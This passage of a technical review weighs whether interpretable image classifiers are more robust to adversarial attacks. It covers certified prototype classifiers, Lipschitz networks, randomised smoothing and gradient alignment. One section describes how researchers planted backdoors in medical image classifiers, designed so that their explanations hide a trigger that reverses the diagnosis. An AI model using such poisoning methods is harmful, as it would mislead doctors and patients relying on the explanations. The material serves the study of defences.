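The ordinary classifier was slightly more stable throughout, but after correction for multiple tests, the difference was statistically significant only when five concepts were switched. On a dataset with ten easily distinguished classes, both models' labels almost never changed until ten concepts were switched.

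The result changed when Zhang and colleagues searched for the worst perturbations with one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD. The concept model was more robust to geometric perturbations but less robust to attacks on the concepts. They suggest that the concept layer filters out variation irrelevant to every concept, but gives anyone who can manipulate the concepts a direct way to attack the model. They treat this as a stress test of the whole system, including the generator, rather than a strict comparison of the two classifiers.

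The effect of adding concepts on stability also depends on the task. With 27 concepts, the concept model was marginally more stable than the ordinary one under the largest number of switches (9.29% of labels changed, against 9.42%), but with 36 it was less stable (3.11% against 2.65%).

As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, these tests don't settle how either model would do under the usual pixel attacks. A changed label also isn't always a mistake. If the generator turns a black wing red, the bird may look like another species, and a good classifier should change its label. Zhang and colleagues also added the concept model to an already trained network, so models that learn their concepts from the start may behave differently.

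### Neighbours and curves

In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel proposed deep k-nearest neighbours, a method meant to make classifiers both interpretable and robust. At each layer of a trained network, it finds the training images whose activations are closest to those of the new image. If most of these neighbours are cats at every layer, the method gives the label "cat" high credibility. If their labels differ, a person can look at the images to see why. An adversarial example should produce neighbours with differing labels, because its activations in the early layers still resemble those of its original class.

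Counting neighbours has no useful gradient, which makes the method awkward to attack. In *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2019), Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the count with a smooth function and used gradient descent to move the image towards training images from another class. This was much more effective than earlier attacks on the method.

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks learn a curve for each connection, where an ordinary network learns a single weight. In a small network, a person can plot the curves and sometimes recognise a formula. In *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024), Alter, Lapid and Sipper compared them with ordinary networks, using white-box and black-box attacks on image classifiers of three sizes. The small and medium Kolmogorov-Arnold networks were not consistently more robust than the ordinary ones, but the large ones mostly were. The readability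 of the curves probably doesn't explain this advantage, since a large network has too many curves for anyone to read.

### Can an explanation expose an attack?

If an attacker changes an interpretable classifier's label, the explanation may look wrong, and a person can then overrule the classifier. This possible warning, which an ordinary network doesn't give, is a better argument for interpretable classifiers than the robustness of their labels.

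Baniecki and Biecek found some support for this with PIP-Net, a prototype classifier they trained to recognise malignant skin lesions and abnormal bone X-rays. They planted a backdoor by tampering with the training so that a small pattern in the corner of an image, the trigger, would reverse the diagnosis. With a simple backdoor, one of the displayed prototypes highlighted the trigger, so a doctor who looked at the explanation could have seen that something was wrong.

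They then planted backdoors designed to pass this check. They trained the model on each image with and without a trigger, reversing the label when the trigger was present. For a "disguising" backdoor, an extra loss term kept the model's internal description of the triggered image close to the original model's description of the clean one, so the explanation stayed nearly the same even though the diagnosis changed. For a "red herring" backdoor, they dropped this constraint on triggered images, and the model displayed new evidence for the false diagnosis.

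On skin lesions, the most vulnerable network's accuracy fell only from 87.6% to 87.5% with the disguising backdoor, and the trigger changed 91.0% of its predictions, compared with 97.3% for the red herring. On X-rays, the disguising backdoor was less successful with older networks, changing about 75 to 77% of predictions and lowering accuracy by around 5 points. Some attacks also failed because the trigger was highlighted, usually for one particular trigger or corner.

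Examining all the prototypes in advance wouldn't reveal these backdoors, because the pictures used to illustrate the prototypes contain no triggers. As another safeguard, PIP-Net should abstain when an image matches none of its prototypes, but even without an attack, Baniecki and Biecek's medical models treated about 65% of bird photographs as familiar inputs.

A backdoor requires access to the training process, which an ordinary adversarial attacker doesn't have. But Hoffmann and colleagues' results suggest that pixel changes could do something similar. At 8/255, one attack on ProtoPNet changed every label and another moved the prototypes in nearly every photograph. An attacker could search for a change that does both by adding the two objectives together, though this would be harder than achieving either alone.

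Concept models give a person more to check than a highlighted patch does, because anyone can look at the picture and see whether a concept such as "black wing" is correct. Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept models for secure applications partly for this reason. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose automating a related check by searching for inputs that make a network behave illogically at the level of concepts, as well as inputs that change the final class. For example, a network might report a stop sign but nothing red.

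Such checks fail if the label can change while the list of concepts looks the same. In Sridhar's undefended model, the average change in concept scores needed to change the label was 0.46. Spread evenly over 312 concepts, that is 0.026 each, too little to move most scores across the 0.5 line between "absent" and "present". If an attacker can find pixels that produce this change, the displayed list may stay the same.

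A designer can close this gap by passing only yes-or-no concepts to the second stage. The label then can't change unless at least one concept does, which gives a person a chance to spot the change. With a bird photograph, that person might have to find one wrong answer among 112. With a knee X-ray, the person most likely to notice a false bone spur is a radiologist, who could grade the X-ray without the model.

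## Mathematical guarantees for transparent classifiers

A certificate proves that a classifier is robust to perturbations of one image within one radius, which a failed attack cannot prove. Some very interpretable classifiers have certificates that can be derived in a few lines, and this is the best evidence in favour of transparent designs.

Researchers summarise certificates as certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a classifier's label is correct and provably doesn't change within a stated radius. This share is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, as *LiST* (2026) points out. A certificate for a single image guarantees only that the label won't change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if the classifier is confidently wrong, it will remain wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood.

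### The certificate of a nearest-prototype classifier

A nearest-prototype classifier stores labelled examples, called prototypes, and gives a new image the label of the closest one. The simplest version compares pixels directly, without a neural network, so a person can look at the closest prototype and see why the image received that label.

Let $d^+$ be the distance from an image to the nearest prototype of the right class, and $d^-$ the distance to the nearest prototype of any wrong class. Suppose that an attacker moves the image by a distance $r$. By the triangle inequality, the right prototype is now at most $d^+ + r$ away, and every wrong prototype is still at least $d^- - r$ away. The label can't change as long as

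$$d^+ + r < d^- - r, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r < \frac{d^- - d^+}{2}.$$

If the nearest prototype of the correct class is at distance 3 and the nearest prototype of any other class is at distance 5, no l2 change smaller than 1 can flip the label. This guarantee holds for any attack method and depends only on the two distances, which the classifier has already computed.

The bound is often too cautious. The points equally far from two prototypes $w^+$ and $w^-$ form a flat boundary when distance is measured by the l2 norm, and the exact distance from the image to that boundary is

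$$\frac{(d^-)^2 - (d^+)^2}{2\,\|w^+ - w^-\|_2}.$$

If the two prototypes are 6 apart, this gives (25 − 9)/12, or about 1.33. The simple bound of 1 is exact only if they are 8 apart, which puts the image on the straight line between them.

To fool a classifier with many prototypes, an attacker has to bring the image closer to some prototype of a wrong class than to every prototype of the right class. For l2 distances, a program can find the smallest such change exactly and quickly. For ordinary ReLU networks, the corresponding exact check is NP-complete, so the time it takes can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

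### Learning vector quantization

Learning vector quantization trains the prototypes instead of picking them from the data. The generalized version minimises

$$\frac{d^+ - d^-}{d^+ + d^-},$$

which is −0.25 in the example. Training pulls right prototypes closer and pushes wrong ones away, and so widens the gap on which the certificate depends.

In *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020) proved the simple bound for a broad family of distances. To certify against l-infinity attacks, they trained prototype classifiers that measure distance by the largest difference in any pixel. The table compares these classifiers with a neural network trained so that its robustness can be proved.

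| Dataset and budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Prototypes | 96.3% | 79.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Network trained for provability | 98.3% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Prototypes | 40.7% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Network trained for provability | 49.5% | 32.0% |

An undefended convolutional network has 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adversarial perturbations of 8/255, so the prototype classifier's proved accuracy of 20.4% is a real gain from its design. But the prototype classifier mislabels most clean photographs, and the defended network has higher clean and proved accuracy.

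The prototypes' main advantage is speed. Saralajew and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 15 seconds. Randomised smoothing, a method for certifying ordinary networks, took the same time to certify one image.

### Tighter proofs on MNIST

In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) replaced the simple bound with the exact calculation. They also required pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, which rules out some attacks. For Saralajew and colleagues' l2 prototypes, the simple bound had certified 34.4% of MNIST digits at a radius of 1.58, while the exact robust accuracy was 67.1%.

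Voráček and Hein then trained 400 prototypes per digit to maximise a tighter bound. These are the results at the same radius:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voráček and Hein's prototypes | 97.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Saralajew and colleagues' prototypes | 95.8% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Nearest training image | 96.9% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| GloRob, a Lipschitz-bounded network | 97.0% | 62.8% | 81.9% |
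| OrthConv, a network with orthogonal convolutions | 98.1% | 61.0% | 75.5% |

The new prototypes have the highest certified accuracy, at 73.0%, but they may not be the most robust classifier, because GloRob's true robust accuracy lies somewhere between 62.8% and 81.9%. The prototypes' upper and lower bounds are equal, so a stronger attack would not lower their figure.

One set of prototypes can also provide guarantees in several norms, because only the denominator of the distance formula changes from one norm to another. Voráček and Hein proved that 85.8% of digits keep their correct label against any l1 change up to 1, any l2 change up to 0.3 and any l-infinity change up to 0.1. A neural network trained for the same purpose had a certified accuracy of 79.2%.

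### Photographs and a perceptual distance

Pixel distances are a poor guide to what a photograph shows. On CIFAR-10, Voráček and Hein's l2 prototypes had a clean accuracy of 49.2% and a certified accuracy of 41.9% at a radius of 36/255. GloRob had 77.0% and 58.4%, respectively.

Voráček and Hein also tried LPIPS, a perceptual distance that runs both images through AlexNet and compares the activations. It agrees with people's judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. LPIPS is an ordinary l2 distance between lists of activations, so the same proofs apply. With this distance, the prototype classifier had 80.3% clean accuracy, 70.3% accuracy under their attack, and 40.5% certified accuracy. The baseline, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against perceptual attacks, had 71.6% clean accuracy and 9.8% under attack. Since 40.5% is a lower bound on the prototype classifier's robust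 accuracy and 9.8% is an upper bound on the baseline's, the prototype classifier must be more robust by this measure.

However, the guarantee limits how far the attacker may move AlexNet's activations, not the pixels. A small pixel change can shift the activations a long way, as Szegedy and colleagues found when they made AlexNet label everything "ostrich". Under l-infinity attacks, the perceptual prototypes kept 49% accuracy at 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. A certified accuracy of 40.5% under one distance measure therefore can't be ranked against scores under another.

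The perceptual version is also harder to interpret. Voráček and Hein trained its prototypes as points in activation space, and many such points don't correspond to any image, so there may be no picture of a prototype to show a person.

### Restoring the certificate behind a deep network

For any prototype classifier that compares features from a deep network, including ProtoPNet, the certificate applies to changes in the features rather than in the pixels. If the distances 3 and 5 are between features, the certificate guarantees that the label of an image $x$ stays the same as long as its features $\phi(x)$ move by less than 1. If the network can stretch a small pixel change 100-fold, an attacker can move the features that far with a pixel change of 0.01.

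The certificate becomes useful again if the stretching has a known limit. A network is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for every pair of images. If the classifier is robust to feature changes up to a radius $r$, it is robust to pixel changes up to $r/L$, because a pixel change of that size moves the features by at most $L \cdot r/L = r$. With $r = 1$ and $L = 2$, the certified pixel radius is 0.5.

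Designers can't enlarge the radius just by making $L$ smaller. If a network halves all distances between features, it halves both $L$ and the gap between prototypes, so $r/L$ stays the same. Training has to keep the classes far apart while limiting $L$.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, tried to do this with a penalty. For each training image $x_i$, the program creates a neighbour $y_i$ by adding random noise, and adds to the loss

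$$\big[\,\|\phi(x_i) - \phi(y_i)\|^2 - L^2\,\|x_i - y_i\|^2\,\big]_+,$$

where the plus sign means that only positive values count. They set $L$ to 0.032 and trained a small convolutional network together with a linear final layer. They then froze the network and fitted two alternatives to the linear layer on the same features: a support vector machine (which seeks the widest margin between classes) and learned prototypes. The prototypes are stored as images, one per class, so a person can look at them.

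On MNIST, the prototype model with the penalty had 98.1% accuracy on clean images and 52.9% under PGD at a budget of 0.20. Every model without the penalty had nearly zero accuracy at that budget. The mean l2 change needed for a Carlini-Wagner attack rose from 1.57 to 2.93.

These figures come from attacks. The theorem doesn't apply to the trained network, because the penalty only discourages stretching between sampled pairs. The network exceeded the limit on 25% of the pairs for MNIST and 95% for CIFAR-10, where the average stretch was 2.5 times the limit. Even if the network had stayed within the limit for every random neighbour, that would prove little about the worst direction. In the linear example used to derive FGSM, the attacker's direction changed the score about 55 times as much as a typical random one.

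The gain was much less clear on photographs:

| Prototype model | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: mean Carlini-Wagner change | Imagenette: clean accuracy | Imagenette: mean Carlini-Wagner change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 79.2% | 0.194 | 76.4% | 0.387 |
| With the penalty | 76.5% | 0.194 | 67.2% | 0.414 |

On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the difference is within the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-10, the penalised prototypes were the most robust of the six models under FGSM and PGD, but they showed no improvement under the Carlini-Wagner attack, and a typical change of 0.194 is less than half of RobustBench's l2 budget. Khan and colleagues concede that people would still recognise CIFAR-10 images changed enough to fool the model.

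The 52.9% may be too high, because the PGD attack used a single restart and no query attack was run to check it. Khan and colleagues also report a mistake in their early experiments that other testers could make. They included the penalty in the loss that the attack tried to raise, which misdirected the attack and made the model look much more robust. Saralajew and colleagues' shallow prototypes have a proved accuracy of 79.4% on MNIST at a larger perturbation budget, so on digits the deep network adds less than two points of clean accuracy but lacks the proof.

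### Certificates for ordinary networks

A Lipschitz limit works without prototypes. If a network's class scores are Lipschitz with constant $L$ in the l2 norm, the certified radius of an image is

$$\frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With scores of 2.0 and 1.3 and $L = 1$, the radius is 0.7/1.41, or about 0.5. The prototype certificate works the same way, because moving an image by $r$ can't change its distance to a prototype by more than $r$.

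It is hard to build a network whose $L$ is both small and known. A linear layer increases the distance between two inputs by at most a factor of its largest singular value, ReLU never increases it, and multiplying the layers' factors gives an upper bound on $L$. If each of ten layers has a factor of 3, the bound is 59,049, and the certified radius is practically zero. Designers therefore build layers that can't increase distances, usually from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect inputs without changing the distances between them.

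Work on CIFAR-10 usually tests such networks at an l2 radius of 36/255. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports 64.3% certified accuracy, presumably at that radius, and 74% clean accuracy. The same kind of network tuned for clean accuracy reached 91.5%. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 points at a radius of 1. They dropped convolutions because a convolution that filters each channel separately preserves all lengths only if it just shifts the image, possibly flipping its sign.

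These radii are small compared with those in the empirical benchmarks. An l2 radius of 36/255 covers every l-infinity attack on a CIFAR-10 image only up to 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness level.

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate to any classifier, however opaque. It adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits the standard l2 guarantee to Cohen and colleagues, and *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives the radius as

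$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_1$ is a lower confidence bound on the winning label's share of the vote, and $p_2$ is an upper confidence bound on the runner-up's share. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, $p_1$ is 0.9 and $p_2$ is 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

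The guarantee can fail with a small, chosen probability, because it rests on a sample of votes. Sampling also caps the radius. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident only that $p_1$ is at least 0.99993, which with $\sigma = 0.5$ gives a radius of about 1.9. The cap probably explains why, in Voráček and Hein's comparison on MNIST, a smoothed network with $\sigma = 0.5$ had a certified accuracy of 81.8% at a radius of 1.5 but 0% at a radius of 2. Their prototypes scored 75.5% and 56.1% at those radii.

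*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 under the l1 norm, which measures the total size of all changes. With uniform noise, its method reaches 86.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at a radius of 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for a 2020 method. The method treats the network as linear near each image, so these figures are reliable only to the extent that the approximation holds. Even a radius of 3 is small, since changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 makes a total change of about 96.

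*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* applies the same technique to maps of the pixels that matter for a decision. It proves for individual pixels that a small change to the image won't alter whether the map marks them as important. An opaque classifier can therefore have an explanation that is guaranteed to be stable, while a small change can move ProtoPNet's built-in explanation from a bird's head to its stomach.

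### BagNets and patches

BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019, are convolutional networks designed to be interpretable. A BagNet computes evidence for each class separately from each small window of the image, for example 17 × 17 pixels, and then averages the evidence across windows. A person can therefore see exactly which windows contributed evidence for "cat" and how much.

Small windows also limit the reach of a patch attack. If the windows are 8 pixels apart on a 224 × 224 image, there are 26 × 26 = 676 of them. A patch 31 pixels wide, covering about 2% of the image, can overlap at most 6 windows in each direction, or 36 in total, so it can't affect the other 640. In a standard deep network, each position in the last layers draws on most or all of the image, so a patch anywhere can affect most or all of those positions.

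Small windows alone don't give a certificate, because an attacker could make a single window produce enormous evidence. Later defences clip each window's evidence to a fixed range or discard suspicious windows. If the evidence for each class must lie between 0 and 1, the patch can take at most 36 from the right class's total and add at most 36 to a wrong class's. If "cat" leads "dog" by 400 to 300, the patch can't put "dog" ahead, because it can reduce the lead by at most 72.

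This certificate does not protect against changes of 8/255 spread over the whole image, because they reach every window. A patch certificate also does not require a readable network, since PatchCleanser, a later method, works with any classifier. It covers the image with masks large enough to hide the patch and compares the labels that the classifier gives to the masked versions. If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the final answer.

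### Generative classifiers

A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like and asks which class would most plausibly have produced the input. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues trained one generator per digit and classified an image by which generator could reproduce it best. This amounts to a prototype classifier whose infinitely many prototypes are the images the generators can produce. They derived a lower bound on the l2 change needed to alter the classification of each image. But the search may miss the best reproduction, and if it misses a closer image of a wrong class, the true distance is smaller than the calculated one.

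Generalized tangent learning vector quantization avoids this problem. Its prototypes form flat surfaces, one or more per class, and the nearest point on a flat surface has an exact formula. Saralajew and colleagues used it with the simple bound to certify 44.7% of MNIST digits at an l2 radius of 1.58.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, tested robustness experimentally instead of proving bounds. They argued that adversarial examples lie far from the images typical of any class, so a generative classifier should resist them or detect them as improbable. Their classifiers were more robust than ordinary networks on MNIST and on a two-class task of telling airplanes from frogs. In the main tests, the attacker could compute gradients through the classifier but didn't know about the detector that rejected improbable images. On all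 ten CIFAR-10 classes, their two fully generative models had clean accuracy below 50%, so they combined generative classifiers with features from an ordinary VGG-16 network.

Later work mostly contradicted them. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke or weakened thirteen defences, including theirs. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2020), Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues trained robust generative classifiers for MNIST but found that the robustness did not extend to CIFAR-10. They also proved that even a nearly perfect generative classifier is not guaranteed to detect adversarial examples.

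The idea has since worked better with diffusion models, which are large neural networks whose workings are not transparent, and it now has a proof. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) bounds how fast such a classifier's scores can change and combines this with added noise. It reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 above 80% at an l2 radius of 0.25 and above 70% at 0.5.

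### What does the proving

Two relatives of the certified prototype classifiers keep the prototypes but lose the robustness. Generalized matrix learning vector quantization multiplies the image and the prototypes by a learned matrix before comparing them. The matrix is a useful guide to which inputs matter, and doctors have used it to find markers of malignant tumours. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, ran several l2 attacks on each MNIST digit and recorded the smallest change that worked:

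| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Median l2 change needed | Accuracy at an l2 budget of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99% | 1.5 | 50% |
| Prototypes, pixel distance | 95% | 2.1 | 68% |
| Prototypes, distance after a learned matrix | 93% | 0.6 | 3% |

The matrix version has a valid certificate in its own distance, but the matrix can stretch some directions far more than others, and an attacker will use those directions. Even a single linear layer can therefore weaken robustness, as the deep network does in ProtoPNet.

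Robust soft learning vector quantization keeps the prototypes, but it uses a softmax to turn the distances into probabilities and trains with cross-entropy, as an ordinary network does. That loss does not reward a wide gap between distances. In Saralajew and colleagues' 2020 tests on MNIST, it had the higher clean accuracy, 98.3%, and PGD at 0.3 reduced that accuracy to 0%.

The choice of distance also determines how hard the exact calculation is. Voráček and Hein proved that finding the smallest successful change is NP-hard when prototypes are compared by their largest pixel difference, even though these prototypes are as easy to look at as those compared by l2 distance.

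These proofs therefore don't depend on readability. The proofs for prototypes need a distance that small pixel changes can't alter much, and the proofs for BagNets need small windows with bounded evidence. Opaque networks can also be certified by limiting how much a change in the input can change the output, or by using added noise or masks. Readability can help indirectly, because a rule simple enough to follow is often simple enough to bound. Even then, the guarantee may cover only tiny changes. As Brau and colleagues point out, every linear classifier has an exact certificate, because the distance to its boundary has a formula, but it can still be easy to fool if its images lie close to that boundary.

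## Whether robust training makes a network more interpretable

Interpretable designs have rarely made networks robust, but training a network to be robust could make it more interpretable. Many researchers describe adversarially trained networks as easier to interpret than ordinary ones. That description combines three claims with different levels of support. The evidence is strong that robust networks have clearer input gradients, mixed on whether clear gradients make a network robust, and mostly against the idea that robust networks classify images as people do.

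### What researchers measure

An input gradient has one number per pixel value, so researchers can display it as a picture. For an ordinary network, the picture looks like static. Researchers call gradients perceptually aligned if they make sense to a person, for example because they trace the edges of the object. The usual check is to follow the gradient much further than a normal attack would and judge by eye whether the image turns into a recognisable example of the new class.

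In these studies, a saliency map is the gradient of a single class score. Researchers can calculate how well it aligns with the image, which makes it easier to compare across networks. Instead of using gradients, other researchers compare the labels people give to images with the network's.

None of these measures shows how a network reaches a decision. An input gradient shows which pixels would change the output, but not what the layers in between represent. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase superposition, so a network's gradients could become clearer while its inner features become more entangled.

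### Robust networks have clearer gradients

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared the gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The gradients were only scaled and clipped for display. Those of the ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features. When the researchers ran PGD with a very large perturbation budget, attacks on the robust networks often produced images that looked like another class, while attacks on the ordinary networks produced images that looked like noisy copies of the original.

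Tsipras and colleagues called these experiments "only exploratory", but later work supports them. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found the same effect under randomised smoothing, so it isn't limited to adversarial training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) measured the effect in Swin-B, an ImageNet transformer. The correlation between the strength of the saliency map and the strength of the image's edges was −0.45 for the ordinary network and +0.56 for the adversarially trained one.

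More robustness doesn't always make gradients clearer, though. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that gradients' alignment with human perception peaks at an intermediate level of robustness and then declines.

### Why distance to the boundary affects the saliency map

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proposed a formal explanation. For an image $x$ and the score $\Psi$ of the predicted class, they define alignment as

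$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x^\top \nabla \Psi(x)|}{\|\nabla \Psi(x)\|_2} = \|x\|_2\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where θ is the angle between the image and its saliency map. For a two-class linear classifier with score $w^\top x$, the saliency map is $w$, and $\alpha(x)$ is exactly the l2 distance from the image to the decision boundary. If the image is (0.6, 0.8) and the weights are also (0.6, 0.8), both quantities equal 1. If the weights are (1, 0), both equal 0.6. A classifier of this kind can be robust at an image only if its weights resemble that image.

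Adding a constant to the score weakens the link. With weights (1, 0) and a constant of −0.5, the score is 0.1, so the boundary is only 0.1 away, but the alignment is still 0.6. Deep networks have many such constants. For ReLU networks, Etmann and colleagues could prove only that an approximate distance to the boundary is at most the alignment plus error terms that may be large.

The experiments used 16 MNIST networks and a set of ImageNet ResNet-50s, made robust to different degrees by a penalty on the input gradient. On both datasets, the median alignment between an image and its saliency map rose with the median distance to the decision boundary, although it levelled off on MNIST. For individual images, alignment and distance were closely related on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. A user can therefore learn almost nothing from a clear saliency map for one photograph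 about how easily an attacker could change that photograph's label.

Saliency maps can also mislead in a more basic way. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of a standard classifier can be changed arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or loss. One way is to add the same function of the image to every class score. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so every probability and every adversarial example stays the same. But the gradient of each score now includes the gradient of the added function, and a designer could choose that function so that its gradient looks like the outline of a bird.

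### Penalising the input gradient

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tried to produce both properties at once by adding the squared size of the input gradient to the training loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda\, \big\|\nabla_x L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)\big\|_2^2 \Big]$$

When a network's input gradient is small, very small changes to the input have little effect on its output. Ross and Doshi-Velez penalized large input gradients while training networks on images of handwritten digits, letters and house numbers, and they thought the resulting gradients looked smoother and more meaningful.

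They then showed 11 people 30 attacked images each and asked them to name the two most plausible labels for each image. Every image had fooled a network into giving a label chosen by the attacker. Papernot and colleagues' saliency-map attack produced the digits, and a repeated, targeted version of FGSM produced the house numbers.

| Network | Digits: person chose the attacker's label | Digits: mistake counted as reasonable | House numbers: person chose the attacker's label | House numbers: mistake counted as reasonable |
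|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| Defensive distillation | 0.0% | 23.5% | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% | 46.3% | 81.5% |

The penalised networks' mistakes seemed more plausible to people, but the pilot was small, and the differences from the ordinary network in unreasonable mistakes had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A mistake also counted as reasonable if the participant found the image unrecognisable, so an attack could make a network's mistakes look more reasonable by ruining the image. Ross and Doshi-Velez didn't include adversarially trained networks in the pilot.

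Their evidence of robustness was even weaker. It came mainly from single-step attacks computed on other networks, and they conceded that the penalised networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks". They did not run PGD with restarts, a Carlini-Wagner attack or a query attack.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, wrote that gradient penalties had not so far matched multi-step adversarial training, and they worked out why a small gradient isn't enough. Suppose the loss has to rise by $G$ before the label changes. For l-infinity attacks, an image is safe at budget ε if

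$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1 + \omega(\varepsilon) \le G,$$

where $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is the most that the loss can rise above its straight-line approximation within the budget. If the gradient's entries add up to 10 in absolute size, then at 8/255 the slope accounts for a rise of at most 0.31. With $G = 1$, the image is safe if curvature adds no more than 0.69. If curvature can add 0.9, the guarantee fails although the gradient hasn't changed. Finlay and Oberman checked their own penalised networks with gradient-free attacks and reported robustness competitive with standard adversarial training.

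Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues answered much of the question by running AutoAttack on ImageNet networks with perturbations of up to 4/255. The ResNet-50 networks differ in whether they use ReLU or GeLU, a similar activation function without the sharp corner at zero.

| Network | Robust accuracy, gradient penalty | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 51.58% | 56.12% |
| ResNet-50 with GeLU | 30.00% | 32.64% |
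| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 6.82% | 31.60% |

The penalty therefore gives real robustness on smooth networks, with about 60% of the computation of adversarial training and no attacked images. Training failed on the ReLU network, which reached only 16.94% accuracy on clean images. The penalty acts on the gradient's size and changes its appearance only as a by-product, so these results can't show whether clear-looking gradients make a network robust.

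### Training only for clear gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, separated the two by training for the direction of the gradient and ignoring its size. For each image $x$ and each class $k$, they chose a target direction $g_k(x)$ and added a penalty for any mismatch:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_k \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_\theta(x)_k,\; g_k(x)\big)\Big)$$

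The simplest targets point from the current image towards a picture of class $k$. The picture can be one arbitrary example, the average of all examples, or the example nearest to the current image. A more principled target comes from a diffusion model, which can estimate how to change an image to make it more typical of a class. The networks never trained on attacked images. These are the AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

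| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 0.5 | Robust accuracy, l-infinity 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one example | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients towards the nearest example | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
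| Adversarial training, l2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, l-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Training for aligned gradients raised robustness from zero. Against l2 attacks, the best version came within about five points of l2 adversarial training. At the standard l-infinity budget it was nearly 14 points behind, and the adversarially trained baseline was itself weak, since Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues got 48.20% robust accuracy from PGD adversarial training on the same architecture. Aligned gradients did better where adversarial training performs poorly. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, they gave 43.53% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 28.30% for adversarial training.

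Ganz and colleagues also found that a heavier penalty made gradients look more meaningful and networks more robust. This is the best evidence that clear gradients help cause robustness, but a penalty that makes the network change steadily in the direction of real images may also smooth it in ways unrelated to how the gradient looks.

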